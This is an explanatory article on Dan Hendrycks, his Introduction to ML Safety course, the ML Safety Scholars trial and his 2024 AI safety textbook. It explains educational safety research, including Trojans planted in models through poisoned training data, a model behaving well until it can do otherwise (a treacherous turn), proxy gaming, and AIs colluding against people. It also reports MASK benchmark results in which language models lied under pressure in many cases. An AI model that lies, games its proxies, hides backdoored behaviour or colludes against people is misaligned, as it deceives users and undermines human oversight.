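# Dan Hendrycks, the Introduction to ML Safety course and its textbook

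## Dan Hendrycks and the making of the course

Dan Hendrycks (born in 1994 or 1995) is an American machine learning researcher and the director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that he founded with Oliver Zhang in 2022. That year he also released *Introduction to ML Safety*, a free online course for people who already know deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The course divides technical safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. His 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, adapts the material for readers without a technical background. In 2026 he added an introductory course on the teaching platform Coursera.

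Machine learning, the "ML" of the course's title, is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer, so nobody can read the code and work out what the program will do in a situation unlike the ones in its training data. Machine learning safety research tries to make such systems dependable and to limit the damage when they fail. Much of it concerns fairly ordinary failures, such as an image classifier that mislabels a blurry photograph with high confidence. Hendrycks cares about the field mostly because of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an event that permanently curtails humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as existential even if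 everyone survived it.

### Research career

Hendrycks grew up in an evangelical Christian household in Marshfield, Missouri. He received a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. He has named *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines more intelligent than people, as one of the things that turned him toward AI safety.

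His most widely used piece of work has nothing to do with safety, and he did it as an undergraduate. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel proposed the Gaussian Error Linear Unit, or GELU, an activation function. (An activation function is the small nonlinear step that a neural network applies to the number each of its units computes. Without it, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear formula.) The definition is

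GELU(x) = x · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve comes out at or below x. An input of 3 passes through almost unchanged, at 2.996. An input of 1 shrinks to about 0.84, and an input of −1 becomes about −0.16. The usual choice at the time, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns every negative number into zero, which puts a sharp corner at zero; GELU replaces the corner with a smooth bend. According to MATS's *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile from a training program for AI safety researchers, it is the most-used activation function in leading models, with BERT, GPT and Vision Transformers as the examples. That fits the models of around 2020 better than more recent ones, many of which use gated variants, but it does give an idea of the function's reach.

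He is also the main author of the 2020 paper that introduced MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored about 44%. Within a few years, the best models scored so high that the test was little use for comparing them. Hendrycks and the data-labeling company Scale AI then put together a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, with about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. When it came out in January 2025, the leading models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly, though scores have risen steeply since.

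Hendrycks was also doing safety research at the same time, and the course's syllabus draws a good deal on it. Also in 2016, he and Gimpel showed that the probability a classifier gives its top prediction can serve as a rough warning sign, since it tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong or the input is unlike its training data. A later paper with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich improved detection by training the detector on a large collection of unusual examples, so that it would learn to flag others it had never seen. In 2021, Hendrycks and his coauthors tested whether game-playing agents could be steered away from immoral actions in text adventures. Anomaly detection and machine ethics both became lectures in the course. His more recent work includes representation engineering, in which researchers look for concepts such as honesty in a network's internal activity and try to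 adjust them there. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes it as the project of his 2023 fellowship from that foundation.

Besides teaching, CAIS runs a computing cluster for safety researchers and has paid for a fellowship for philosophy professors. It is best known for its one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to TIME, more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it.

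### Advisory work for AI companies

Hendrycks took his first company role in 2023, as safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's new AI company. When reports appeared that spring that Musk would found a new AI organization, the CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that another competitor would probably leave developers with less time and attention for safety. Hendrycks also emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, with questions about the company, TIME reported. According to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography for a Singapore conference on AI, his terms were a symbolic salary of $1 and no equity.

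In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI. Some biographies put this salary at one dollar too, but in a statement printed in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024), he put it at "12x my xAI role", meaning $12 a year, again without equity.

Pay that low shows he wasn't doing it for the money, but it is weaker evidence against other kinds of attachment. Hendrycks explained his advisory role at Scale AI by saying that he and the company had been collaborating on research and model evaluations for the past year, so he was advising a partner whose cooperation his own projects relied on. It is hard to tell from outside whether that ever affected his judgment.

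The conflict-of-interest complaint that gained attention concerned a different company, Gray Swan AI, a startup that builds tools for auditing the risks of AI models. Hendrycks was an investor in it in 2024, when he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety rules for developers of the most powerful models. CAIS's advocacy arm was among the bill's sponsors. Goldman recounts that critics pointed out the bill would require the companies it covered to use auditing tools. Hendrycks answered on X that he would divest from Gray Swan and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it never brought Gray Swan any customers. The divestment seems a reasonable answer to the concern about future profits, but it came only after the criticism, and he had held the investment during the negotiations over the bill.

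By late 2026 Hendrycks had stopped advising AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Michael Barbaro, moderating a panel at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on November 18, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several companies until hours earlier. The timing was probably deliberate, since Hendrycks used the panel to call for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, and the same day CAIS published a statement it had organized against the AI company Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

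### The gap the course was meant to fill

None of these company ties existed when Hendrycks wrote the course. He had worked on it for eight months when CAIS announced it in August 2022. CAIS wrote in the announcement that some people who wanted to do safety research didn't know where to begin, and that a long list of papers and blog posts was a poor introduction to the field.

One well-regarded curriculum already existed, Richard Ngo's AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks). CAIS called the curriculum the best resource for a conceptual overview and did not try to replace it. But CAIS found no course on empirical safety research, in which people train models, attack them, measure them and publish the results. Nobody had built a university-style safety course either, with lectures, readings and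 graded work, so professors who wanted to teach the subject had no ready-made materials.

The remaining complaint was that most of the existing material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea that AI might end humanity. CAIS wanted to recruit the many machine learning researchers who are less open to it. Hendrycks addressed this partly through the order of the material. The opening lecture mentions existential hazards, but the full discussion comes only in the last of the seven sections, after weeks of technical topics that a skeptic could find worthwhile for other reasons. The closing assignment asks students to judge the arguments about AI risk for themselves.

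Because the course emphasized experiments, CAIS left out research areas that did not yet have an empirical machine learning component, including some that people worried about existential risk take seriously. The course therefore covers little theoretical work, such as attempts to define mathematically what it would mean for an agent to accept correction. Someone who took only this course would get a rather partial picture of the field, which is presumably why CAIS was happy to see Ngo's curriculum continue alongside it.

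The lectures are on YouTube, and the slides, readings, notes and assignments are free on the course website. Most sections come with a written assignment, and there are also five programming assignments. One has students implement methods from research on adversarial robustness (the study of inputs designed to fool a model), and another has them look for Trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model through its training data. At release, CAIS described the course as a beta version, with two lectures still to come. In 2023 it also ran the course as an eight-week virtual program.

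### The first trial: ML Safety Scholars

The first group to take the course was the students of Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a paid online program that CAIS organized in the summer of 2022. Most were undergraduates, and many still needed to learn machine learning, so the program covered general machine learning and then deep learning before Hendrycks's course. The program ran for ten weeks, with an optional final project. Thomas Woodside, who managed it, later published a candid report on the program.

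More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Part of the reason for the dropouts was the workload. Applicants had to confirm that they could spare 30 to 40 hours a week, and many thought the figure was exaggerated, though 47% of graduates reported spending more than 30. Women's odds of dropping out were about 5.5 times men's. Woodside gives an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12 for that ratio; at the more common 95% level it would be roughly 1.7 to 18, so the gap looks real but its size is very uncertain. The women who dropped out more often cited other commitments, or personal, family and health reasons. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up sooner with students who fell behind.

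He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, which surprised him. Struggling students copied more. At least two students appeared to have enrolled with no interest in the subject, intending to copy all their work, and CAIS expelled them without pay. The stipend of $4,500 for nine weeks probably contributed to the problem. Woodside still considered it well worth the money, because most graduates said they would not have joined without it.

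The program's most favorable result comes from its exit survey, in which 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them think AI safety was a more important problem and one said less important. Every graduate answered because CAIS required the survey for the final stipend payment. The answers were anonymous, so students had no direct reason to flatter the program, but nobody surveyed the 41 who left. On the pessimistic assumption that none of those 41 changed their minds, the share who came to see the problem as more important would fall from 70% of graduates to about 42% of everyone who started, which is still a lot of people.

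It is harder to say what changed the students' minds, because the survey cannot separate the effect of Hendrycks's lectures from that of the other readings. Students spent only about two weeks on the safety material, rather than the three CAIS had planned, because the deep learning unit was so difficult. Over the summer they also heard outside speakers and read essays such as Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Woodside had assigned because he felt that courses focused on machine learning do not supply the same foundation. Students who mostly hear one side of a question often move toward it, and Woodside conceded that he should have included more counterarguments, such as those of the researcher Katja Grace, which he said he would now add.

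The trial also gave little evidence of how the course would be received by skeptical machine learning researchers, the audience CAIS most wanted to reach and the one for whom Hendrycks had arranged it. CAIS had advertised the program on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a staple topic, and through the channels of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among its main concerns. Only a small group of those admitted had no background in the movement, and most of the scholars had already met the case for worrying about AI. Hendrycks himself says he was never an adherent of effective altruism and that AI safety can stand apart from it, although VentureBeat noted when he joined xAI that he had received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement.

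Woodside drew few conclusions about careers from the survey. He wrote that the real test would be what the students went on to do, and he planned to ask them the following spring. He recommended that any future round drop the general machine learning unit, teach deep learning more slowly, and spend more time on the safety material.

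## What the 2022 course teaches

After an optional review of deep learning, the course begins by breaking a risk into parts. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write the breakdown as an equation:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them when they do. The owners of a chemical plant can make leaks less risky by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

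The course pairs each factor with an area of research. Alignment lowers the hazard, since a model that pursues the right goals is less dangerous. Monitoring lowers exposure by finding hazards early, and robustness lowers vulnerability by helping systems withstand the hazards that monitoring misses. Systemic safety addresses the model's surroundings and can affect all three factors.

To use invented numbers, if the hazard is 0.4 and exposure and vulnerability are 0.5 each, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. Halving all three factors gives 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0125, an eighth of the original risk, without coming close to eliminating any of them. Moderate progress in several areas can therefore greatly reduce risk. The eightfold reduction is only suggestive, though, because Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation notional and use the multiplication sign just to show that the factors interact.

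They also propose dividing the result by people's ability to cope afterwards. If nobody can recover from losing control of a powerful AI, that ability is zero and the risk is infinite. The formula thus treats existential risks as different in kind from other risks, but it can't rank them because they all come out infinite.

### How accidents happen

An accident model is a general account of how things go wrong. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, engineers rely on one even when they are unaware of it, and it determines how they investigate and try to prevent accidents.

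In the Swiss cheese model, each safety measure is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of failures would let one failure in a thousand through. Real layers are rarely independent. An attacker looks for a path through all of them, and a company in a hurry may weaken every layer at once.

The bow tie model puts the dangerous event at the knot, with its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive barriers, such as valve inspections at the chemical plant, go on the left, and measures that limit the damage, such as an evacuation plan, go on the right.

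Both models picture an accident as a chain of events, which can leave out many of its causes. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. An investigator could trace the chain back to a faulty sensor reading and the software that acted on it. But *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also cites the race to keep pace with competitors and the pressure on inspectors, neither of which is a single event in the chain. The course therefore adds STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and regulators. An investigator using STAMP asks why the controls at each level failed to keep the system within safe limits.

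This also matters for choosing research. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it would be a mistake to require every project to show a direct link to a specific failure, since work on safety culture or on making safety features cheaper would rarely qualify.

The four areas come from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper Hendrycks wrote with researchers at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. The course moved honesty from monitoring to alignment and gave a full lecture to cooperative AI, which the paper mentions only as a possible addition. The third area is called "Control" in the Center for AI Safety's undated course description, *Introduction to ML Safety*, and "Alignment" in *Schedule*, the lecture list from around January 2023.

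### Robustness

An image classifier can fail on a picture that looks to any person exactly like a cat, if an attacker has shifted each pixel very slightly in the right direction. Adversarial training stages this attack while the network is still learning:

1. Take a training picture and work out how the network's error would change if each pixel became a little lighter or darker.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error.
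3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further from its original value than a fixed budget, ε, and repeat from the first step, perhaps ten times.
4. Train the network to give the altered picture its correct label.

In symbols, ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error L(θ, x, y) small, where x is a picture and y its label. Adversarial training minimizes the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ no larger than ε,

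so the network learns from something close to the worst picture within the budget.

With ten attack steps for every update, adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. It also makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures, and Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most image classifiers in real use don't use it for such reasons. It offers no guarantee either, because a stronger attack may still succeed. The course also covers certified robustness, which provides a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer. One approach adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the network's answers. If the winning margin is large enough, no small change to the picture can alter the result.

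The connection to existential risk is less obvious. Suppose engineers train one network to score how well a plan fits human values, and a second network to produce plans that score highly. Training then favors any plan that the first network overrates, so the second network in effect attacks the first. The result is proxy gaming, which means scoring well on an imperfect measure of a goal while failing at the goal. A more robust scoring network would be harder to game, but nobody knows what the equivalent of a pixel budget would be for plans, and Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that such distance measures may be irrelevant.

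A second robustness lecture deals with black swans, rare events with extreme effects. Even stop signs have a long tail of odd cases. One may appear on somebody's shirt, or a traffic officer may be holding one upside down, and a self-driving car has to recognize that it shouldn't stop for either.

### Monitoring

An anomaly detector scores each input by how unusual it looks. The simplest version, Hendrycks's 2016 method with Gimpel, gives a high score when the network's top probability is low. The operators choose a threshold, and any input that scores above it goes to a person for review or switches the system to a cautious fallback. Outlier exposure, a later method, trains the network to spread its probability evenly across all the answers when it sees unusual examples. Its top probability then tends to be lower for other unusual inputs too.

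Researchers often grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs will raise more than fifty false alarms for every real one, so many that operators will soon stop paying attention.

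The other monitoring lectures mostly concern what people can learn from a model before they trust it. A weather model is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70% of the days when it predicts a 70% chance of rain. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their operators cannot easily tell when to overrule them. Transparency research studies what happens inside the network. One of its tools, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to an answer, but according to the lecture, many of these maps are fun to look at and explain little.

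Inspection matters most for Trojans, because a model with one passes ordinary tests. An attacker might poison the training data of a face recognition system so that it admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. One way to find the Trojan is to search for a small pattern that pushes many different inputs toward the same answer. The recovered pattern may look nothing like the attacker's, but it can still help engineers train the behavior away. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat Trojans as a small-scale version of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise. They acknowledge that hidden behavior in advanced systems may be very different from anything an attacker plants today.

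### Alignment

The course uses "alignment" narrowly, for work on hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Its first topic is the difference between honesty and truthfulness. A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it internally represents as true. A model that learned from an outdated atlas may be honest when it names the wrong capital, but one that represents a product as dangerous and writes that it is safe is dishonest. A truthfulness test cannot distinguish these two cases, and its scores can rise just because newer models have more knowledge.

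In *The MASK Benchmark*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy. They give the model a prompt that pressures it to say something false, for example in a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms, to find out what the model consistently answers when it has no reason to lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer is correct.

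None of the 30 models tested on 1,500 examples was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, though models often evaded the question instead of lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in about 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60).

Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. The gap between developers is probably the more lasting result, because it suggests that honesty depends on training choices and will not come from scale alone. Researchers now also use MASK to test ways of making models more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for instance, evaluates a method that adjusts their internal activity.

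The other main topic is machine ethics, which the course divides into knowing what is right and doing it. The ETHICS test covers the first by having a model judge short scenarios in terms of justice, virtue, duty, wellbeing and commonsense morality. Jiminy Cricket, the 2021 text-adventure project, covers the second. Hendrycks and his coauthors labeled the morality of actions in the source code of 25 games. They gave the playing agent an "artificial conscience", a model trained on moral judgments that lowers the value the agent assigns to actions that look wrong. The agents behaved less immorally without doing worse at the games. But the games offer few chances to seek power, the behavior that worries Hendrycks most, so the result has little bearing on it. The course was to include a separate lecture on power aversion, but it was still unrecorded in early 2023.

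### Systemic safety

Nuclear weapons worked reliably throughout the Cold War, but misunderstandings between the people in charge of them still brought the world close to disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example to argue that reliable AI will not be safe in the hands of institutions that make poor decisions. The course's first remedy is automated forecasting. Researchers give a model a question about a past event, let it read only what was published beforehand, and ask for a probability. They then score the forecast, often with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. Good scores on past questions would give leaders some reason to trust the model in a crisis, though they might trust it too much.

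The cyberdefense lecture covers detecting intruders and malicious programs and automatically repairing insecure code. Protecting models from theft is also part of AI safety, because stolen models could end up with reckless users. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend sticking to clearly defensive techniques. That is not always easy, because attackers also use fuzzing, a technique on the syllabus that feeds a program odd inputs to expose its bugs.

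Cooperative AI draws on game theory. In a stag hunt, for example, two hunters who go after the stag together might get 4 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts a hare is certain to get 2. If each expects the other to choose the hare, both will, and neither can do better by switching alone. Researchers in this area look for ways to escape such outcomes, both among AIs and between AIs and people. The lecture also warns of "collusion externalities", since AIs that cooperate well with one another might cooperate against people.

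### Safety without added capabilities

The course teaches throughout that safety research should avoid making AI more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not regard capabilities as bad in themselves. A smarter model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it, so the overall effect is unclear. Many other people are also already working on capabilities.

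The rule excludes some work that many researchers count as safety. Training a language model on user preferences makes it more helpful, but users prefer smarter models, so the method may mostly make models smarter. Truthfulness raises a similar problem because part of it is accuracy, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

To check whether a method complies, a researcher measures both the safety goal and something that tracks general ability. A new technique passes, for example, if it raises a detector's AUROC from 80% to 90% while the underlying classifier's accuracy stays at 76%. If the researcher got the same improvement by training a larger classifier whose accuracy also rose, safety has improved only as much as it would have anyway.

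In *Safetywashing* (2024), another paper Hendrycks co-wrote, Ren, Basart and colleagues applied the idea to safety tests. They combined a dozen ability benchmarks into one capabilities score for each model, then checked whether models that ranked high on it also ranked high on the safety tests. For MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 0.79, nearly as high as the correlation between SAT and ACT math scores (0.82). A company could therefore improve on MT-Bench just by building a stronger model and then advertise the result as safety.

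A high correlation is a good reason to distrust a test as a measure of safety progress, but it isn't a reason to reject every method that does well on the test. The two-step check on a particular method is more direct, though it still misses effects outside the model. For example, a safer product may be easier to sell, and the sales can pay for the next, more capable one. Hendrycks and Mazeika admit that even the Jiminy Cricket project had a small side effect of this kind, because the team sped up text generation in a widely used software library to run its experiments in reasonable time.

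Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the dangers of advanced AI at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that there are enough neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use stronger models once others have built them. This answer is persuasive when the safety field is small and the AI industry is large, but it would be less persuasive if the industry slowed down.

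### A participant's objections

Shortly after the release, an engineer from the oil and gas industry took the course and posted a detailed review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, which includes Woodside's replies. The engineer had no working experience in machine learning but knew industrial safety, and liked the course's systematic approach.

The reviewer found the four categories fuzzy, asking, for example, why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to use isn't already aligned. One answer is that its goals may have been wrong from the start. Still, the complaint has some merit, because *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* lists under robustness a digital assistant that competently books a flight to the wrong destination, which could just as well count as a failure of alignment. The reviewer also doubted that systemic safety was a protective barrier. Woodside replied that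 some of it is, such as stopping attackers from stealing a model.

The most precise objection is that "exposure" in the risk equation means coming into contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring "exposes" hazards in the sense of revealing them. An alarm that detects a wet floor doesn't protect someone who walks across it anyway. Woodside did not address the word directly, but in reply to a related complaint about the bow tie diagram, he noted that an anomaly detector could stop an AI from being used in a dangerous situation. That seems to justify pairing monitoring with exposure, provided that a person or an automatic mechanism acts on the warning.

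The reviewer also doubted that techniques for image classifiers, such as training on rotated pictures, would help with far more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, adding only that the techniques can give insight into what general robustness requires. This is a fairly large concession, because the course's robustness examples were mostly images.

Woodside was firmer when the reviewer suggested that making a classifier robust is much the same as making it more capable, which would break the course's own rule. He answered that the two are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate. He was right about adversarial training on images. His answer is weaker for black swan robustness, because larger models generally handle unfamiliar inputs better. He granted that anomaly detection is somewhat more tied to general capabilities.

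Finally, the reviewer wanted a concrete account of how today's systems could lead to an existential catastrophe, but found mostly broad arguments and quotations from famous people. Woodside said the section was unfinished and should be complete by the end of the fall. One reader defended the light treatment as a way to avoid putting off skeptics. By early 2023 the schedule included one more lecture on the subject, in which Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors AIs over humans.

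## How the 2024 textbook changed the material

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put the textbook online in spring 2024 and opened a free course based on it, which it mentioned in the May 1 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter*. In November, Hendrycks (2024) posted the full 603-page text to arXiv. CRC Press published it as a 544-page hardcover on December 31, with a 2025 copyright date. The book is also open access, so readers may share it with credit for noncommercial purposes but may not distribute altered versions.

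Hendrycks wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* for people who may have studied neither AI nor philosophy, and they can skip its few formulas. He argues that making AI safe is a problem for society as well as for machine learning. For example, a company may know how to make its model safer but still release it too early because a rival is about to release its own.

Hendrycks thinks most people approach AI risk with unstated assumptions. He wants to replace these with explicit models that have a long record in other fields, such as game theory and accident analysis. CAIS added in its launch announcement, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, that such models apply to people, companies, states and AI systems alike, so they should stay useful to readers as the technology changes. This is a sensible choice for a textbook in a fast-moving field, since new AI systems won't make game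 theory obsolete. But a tool that works well in engineering may still fit AI badly, and Hendrycks opens his chapter on safety engineering by warning against copying safety measures straight from airplanes or nuclear weapons.

### Where the old material went

The book has three parts. "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" contains an overview of catastrophic risks and a nonmathematical introduction to how AI works. "Safety" has chapters on single-agent safety, safety engineering and complex systems, and "Ethics and Society" covers machine ethics, collective action problems and governance.

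| Topic | 2022 course | 2024 textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, robustness, alignment | A section each | Share the chapter "Single-Agent Safety" |
| Systemic safety | A section | About two pages of the same chapter |
| Proxy gaming and Trojans | Monitoring | Robustness |
| Hazard analysis | Three early lectures | "Safety Engineering" |
| Complex systems | Part of the material on accidents | A chapter |
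| Machine ethics | Part of alignment | "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics" |
| Cooperation | A lecture in systemic safety | Part of "Collective Action Problems" |
| Governance | No lecture of its own | A chapter |

The four research areas at the core of the course take up 61 of the textbook's roughly 490 pages, while "Collective Action Problems" alone takes up 84. The course is still better for learning how to train a robust classifier.

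Some of the changes to the order of the technical material make sense. The course's lecture list, as reproduced in Class Central's *AI Safety*, puts Trojans between transparency and emergent behavior. The book puts them after adversarial examples, since both are attacks on a model. It also groups proxy gaming with them, which fits the course's view of proxy gaming as a kind of attack.

The alignment material now concentrates on deception and power. Hendrycks spends about ten pages on power-seeking, a topic whose lecture was still missing from the course in early 2023. He also covers newer ways to control models, such as machine unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. For example, a developer might remove some virology to make the model less helpful for building a bioweapon. Hendrycks notes that unlearning would be less useful if a little further training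 brought the knowledge back.

The two pages on systemic safety are mostly about using AI for defense. Hendrycks keeps cyberdefense and forecasting and adds protection against pandemics. AI might detect an outbreak in wastewater or flag a suspicious order for synthetic DNA, though he thinks better ventilation and stockpiles of masks could be even more valuable. He has cut the subject less than the page count suggests, because the course's themes of institutions and competition now appear throughout two later chapters.

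The "Safety Engineering" chapter keeps the risk equation and the accident models. In it, Hendrycks also objects to talk of "solving the alignment problem", pointing out that nobody describes progress in AI as "solving the intelligence problem". Risk never falls to zero in practice, and he worries that people who insist on a complete solution will neglect measures that would greatly reduce risk.

### Counting failures

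At 10,000 operations a day, a system that is 99% reliable fails 100 times and one that is 99.9% reliable fails 10 times, although the two percentages look nearly the same. Engineers therefore count "nines of reliability". A 90% reliable system has one nine, a 99% reliable system has two, and so on. If p is the probability that a single operation succeeds, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

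For p = 0.99, the chance of failure is 0.01 and k is 2. k can also be a fraction, so 75% reliability is about 0.6 nines.

Each extra nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer. A system with two nines (99%) runs for about 100 operations on average before failing, and one with three nines (99.9%) runs for about 1,000. Going from 99% to 99.99% is a much bigger improvement than going from 40% to 80%, since it makes the average run 100 times longer rather than three times. Hendrycks observes that if a single failure would destroy civilization, the average run is civilization's expected lifespan, and one more nine multiplies it by ten.

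This arithmetic assumes that failures come at random and at a steady rate. An attacker who finds one input that breaks the system can use it repeatedly, and four nines on ordinary inputs won't help much against that. Hendrycks points out that nines also don't measure how bad each failure is. A board game program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but a failure of the car can kill someone.

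Severity matters most for tail events, the rare, extreme events that include the course's black swans. The COVID-19 pandemic and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 were both tail events. Hendrycks gives an example of many small events with a median impact of 3 and a mean of 4. Adding one event with an impact of 10,000 raises the mean to 14 but barely changes the median. These figures imply about a thousand small events with a combined impact of around 4,000, so the one large event had more impact than all the others together. An analyst who had seen only the small events would have estimated the mean at 4, with no warning that this was far too low.

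Whether this can happen depends on the quantity. Human height has thin tails. Nobody is 100 meters tall, so one more person hardly changes the average. Music income has long tails, and the top 1% of artists earn about 77% of the total. Hendrycks thinks some harms from AI have long tails too. A model might work without trouble for years and then help someone make a bioweapon, and that one event could outweigh everything else about its use. Since nobody can prepare for the details of such an event, he recommends deciding beforehand how the people responsible will meet and choose a response.

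The example is a good reason not to treat a clean record as proof of safety, but it does not help people estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. They have to rely on arguments about how the event might come about, and their estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Competing developers

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study situations in which two sides, each doing what is best for itself, end up worse off than they could have been. Hendrycks introduces it with two burglars deciding whether to inform on each other, then applies it to AI companies. Suppose companies A and B can each delay a product for safety testing or release it early. With the burglars' years in jail as losses, and A's result first in each cell, the payoffs are:

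| | B delays | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | −1, −1 | −8, 0 |
| **A releases early** | 0, −8 | −3, −3 |

A does better to release early whether B delays (0 instead of −1) or releases early (−3 instead of −8). B faces the same choice, so both release early and lose 3 each, although they would have lost only 1 each by waiting. Hendrycks sees something like this in the arrival of AI chatbots. Some companies held theirs back over worries such as misinformation, but those that released first won attention and investment, and the rest hurried to catch up.

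Companies face each other more than once, which can help them cooperate. If A knows that B will punish an early release next time, A may do better by waiting. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the program that often won began by cooperating and then copied its partner's last move. Repetition doesn't help, however, if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can be punished after that round, so both defect in it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is a worry for AI if companies come to believe that whoever builds some very powerful system first will win for good, because they would then be preparing for a last round.

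A regulator could also change the payoffs. Hendrycks adds a penalty of 3 for defecting, which for the companies means releasing early. If its rival delays, a company now does better to delay (−1) than to release early (−3), but if its rival releases early, it still does better to release early (−6) than to delay (−8). This makes the game a stag hunt, like the one in the course, in which each side cooperates only if it trusts the other to do so. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 5 would make delaying the better choice whatever the rival did.

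Hendrycks also describes a more alarming model, in which companies bid with risk instead of money. Whoever tolerates the highest chance of disaster wins the prize, unless the disaster happens, in which case everyone suffers. For two equally informed companies, the model predicts that the risk will climb to about 33%. A break-even calculation gives the same figure. A company with an even chance of winning a prize worth X, and a loss of X if disaster strikes, expects

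(1 − p) · X/2 − p · X,

which reaches zero when the probability of disaster, p, is one third.

Hendrycks calls this a toy model, and its prediction depends heavily on assuming that companies care as much about winning as about avoiding disaster. If the disaster is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the break-even risk of disaster falls to about 5%. That is still a frightening risk if the disaster is human extinction, but companies that understood the stakes would stop much earlier than under the original assumption. Hendrycks expects some of them to misjudge the risk and go further.

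The prisoner's dilemma also leaves out effects on anyone other than the players. Hendrycks makes this point about another of his examples, a price war that hurts two shopkeepers but helps their customers. Releasing a useful and fairly harmless AI product early may also benefit the public. The dilemma explains why companies can find it hard to slow down even when they all want to, but whether they should slow down depends on how dangerous the product is.

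### The moral parliament

An AI that acts for other people will sometimes have to make moral choices, and philosophers have not settled which moral theory is correct. Hendrycks compares three ways of deciding under this uncertainty, using an example in which a murderer asks a man named Alex where Alex's friend Jordan is. Alex gives utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, a 60% chance of being correct. He gives 30% to deontology, which in this example forbids lying even to save a life, and 10% to contractarianism, which bases morality on rules people would agree to and here mildly favors the lie.

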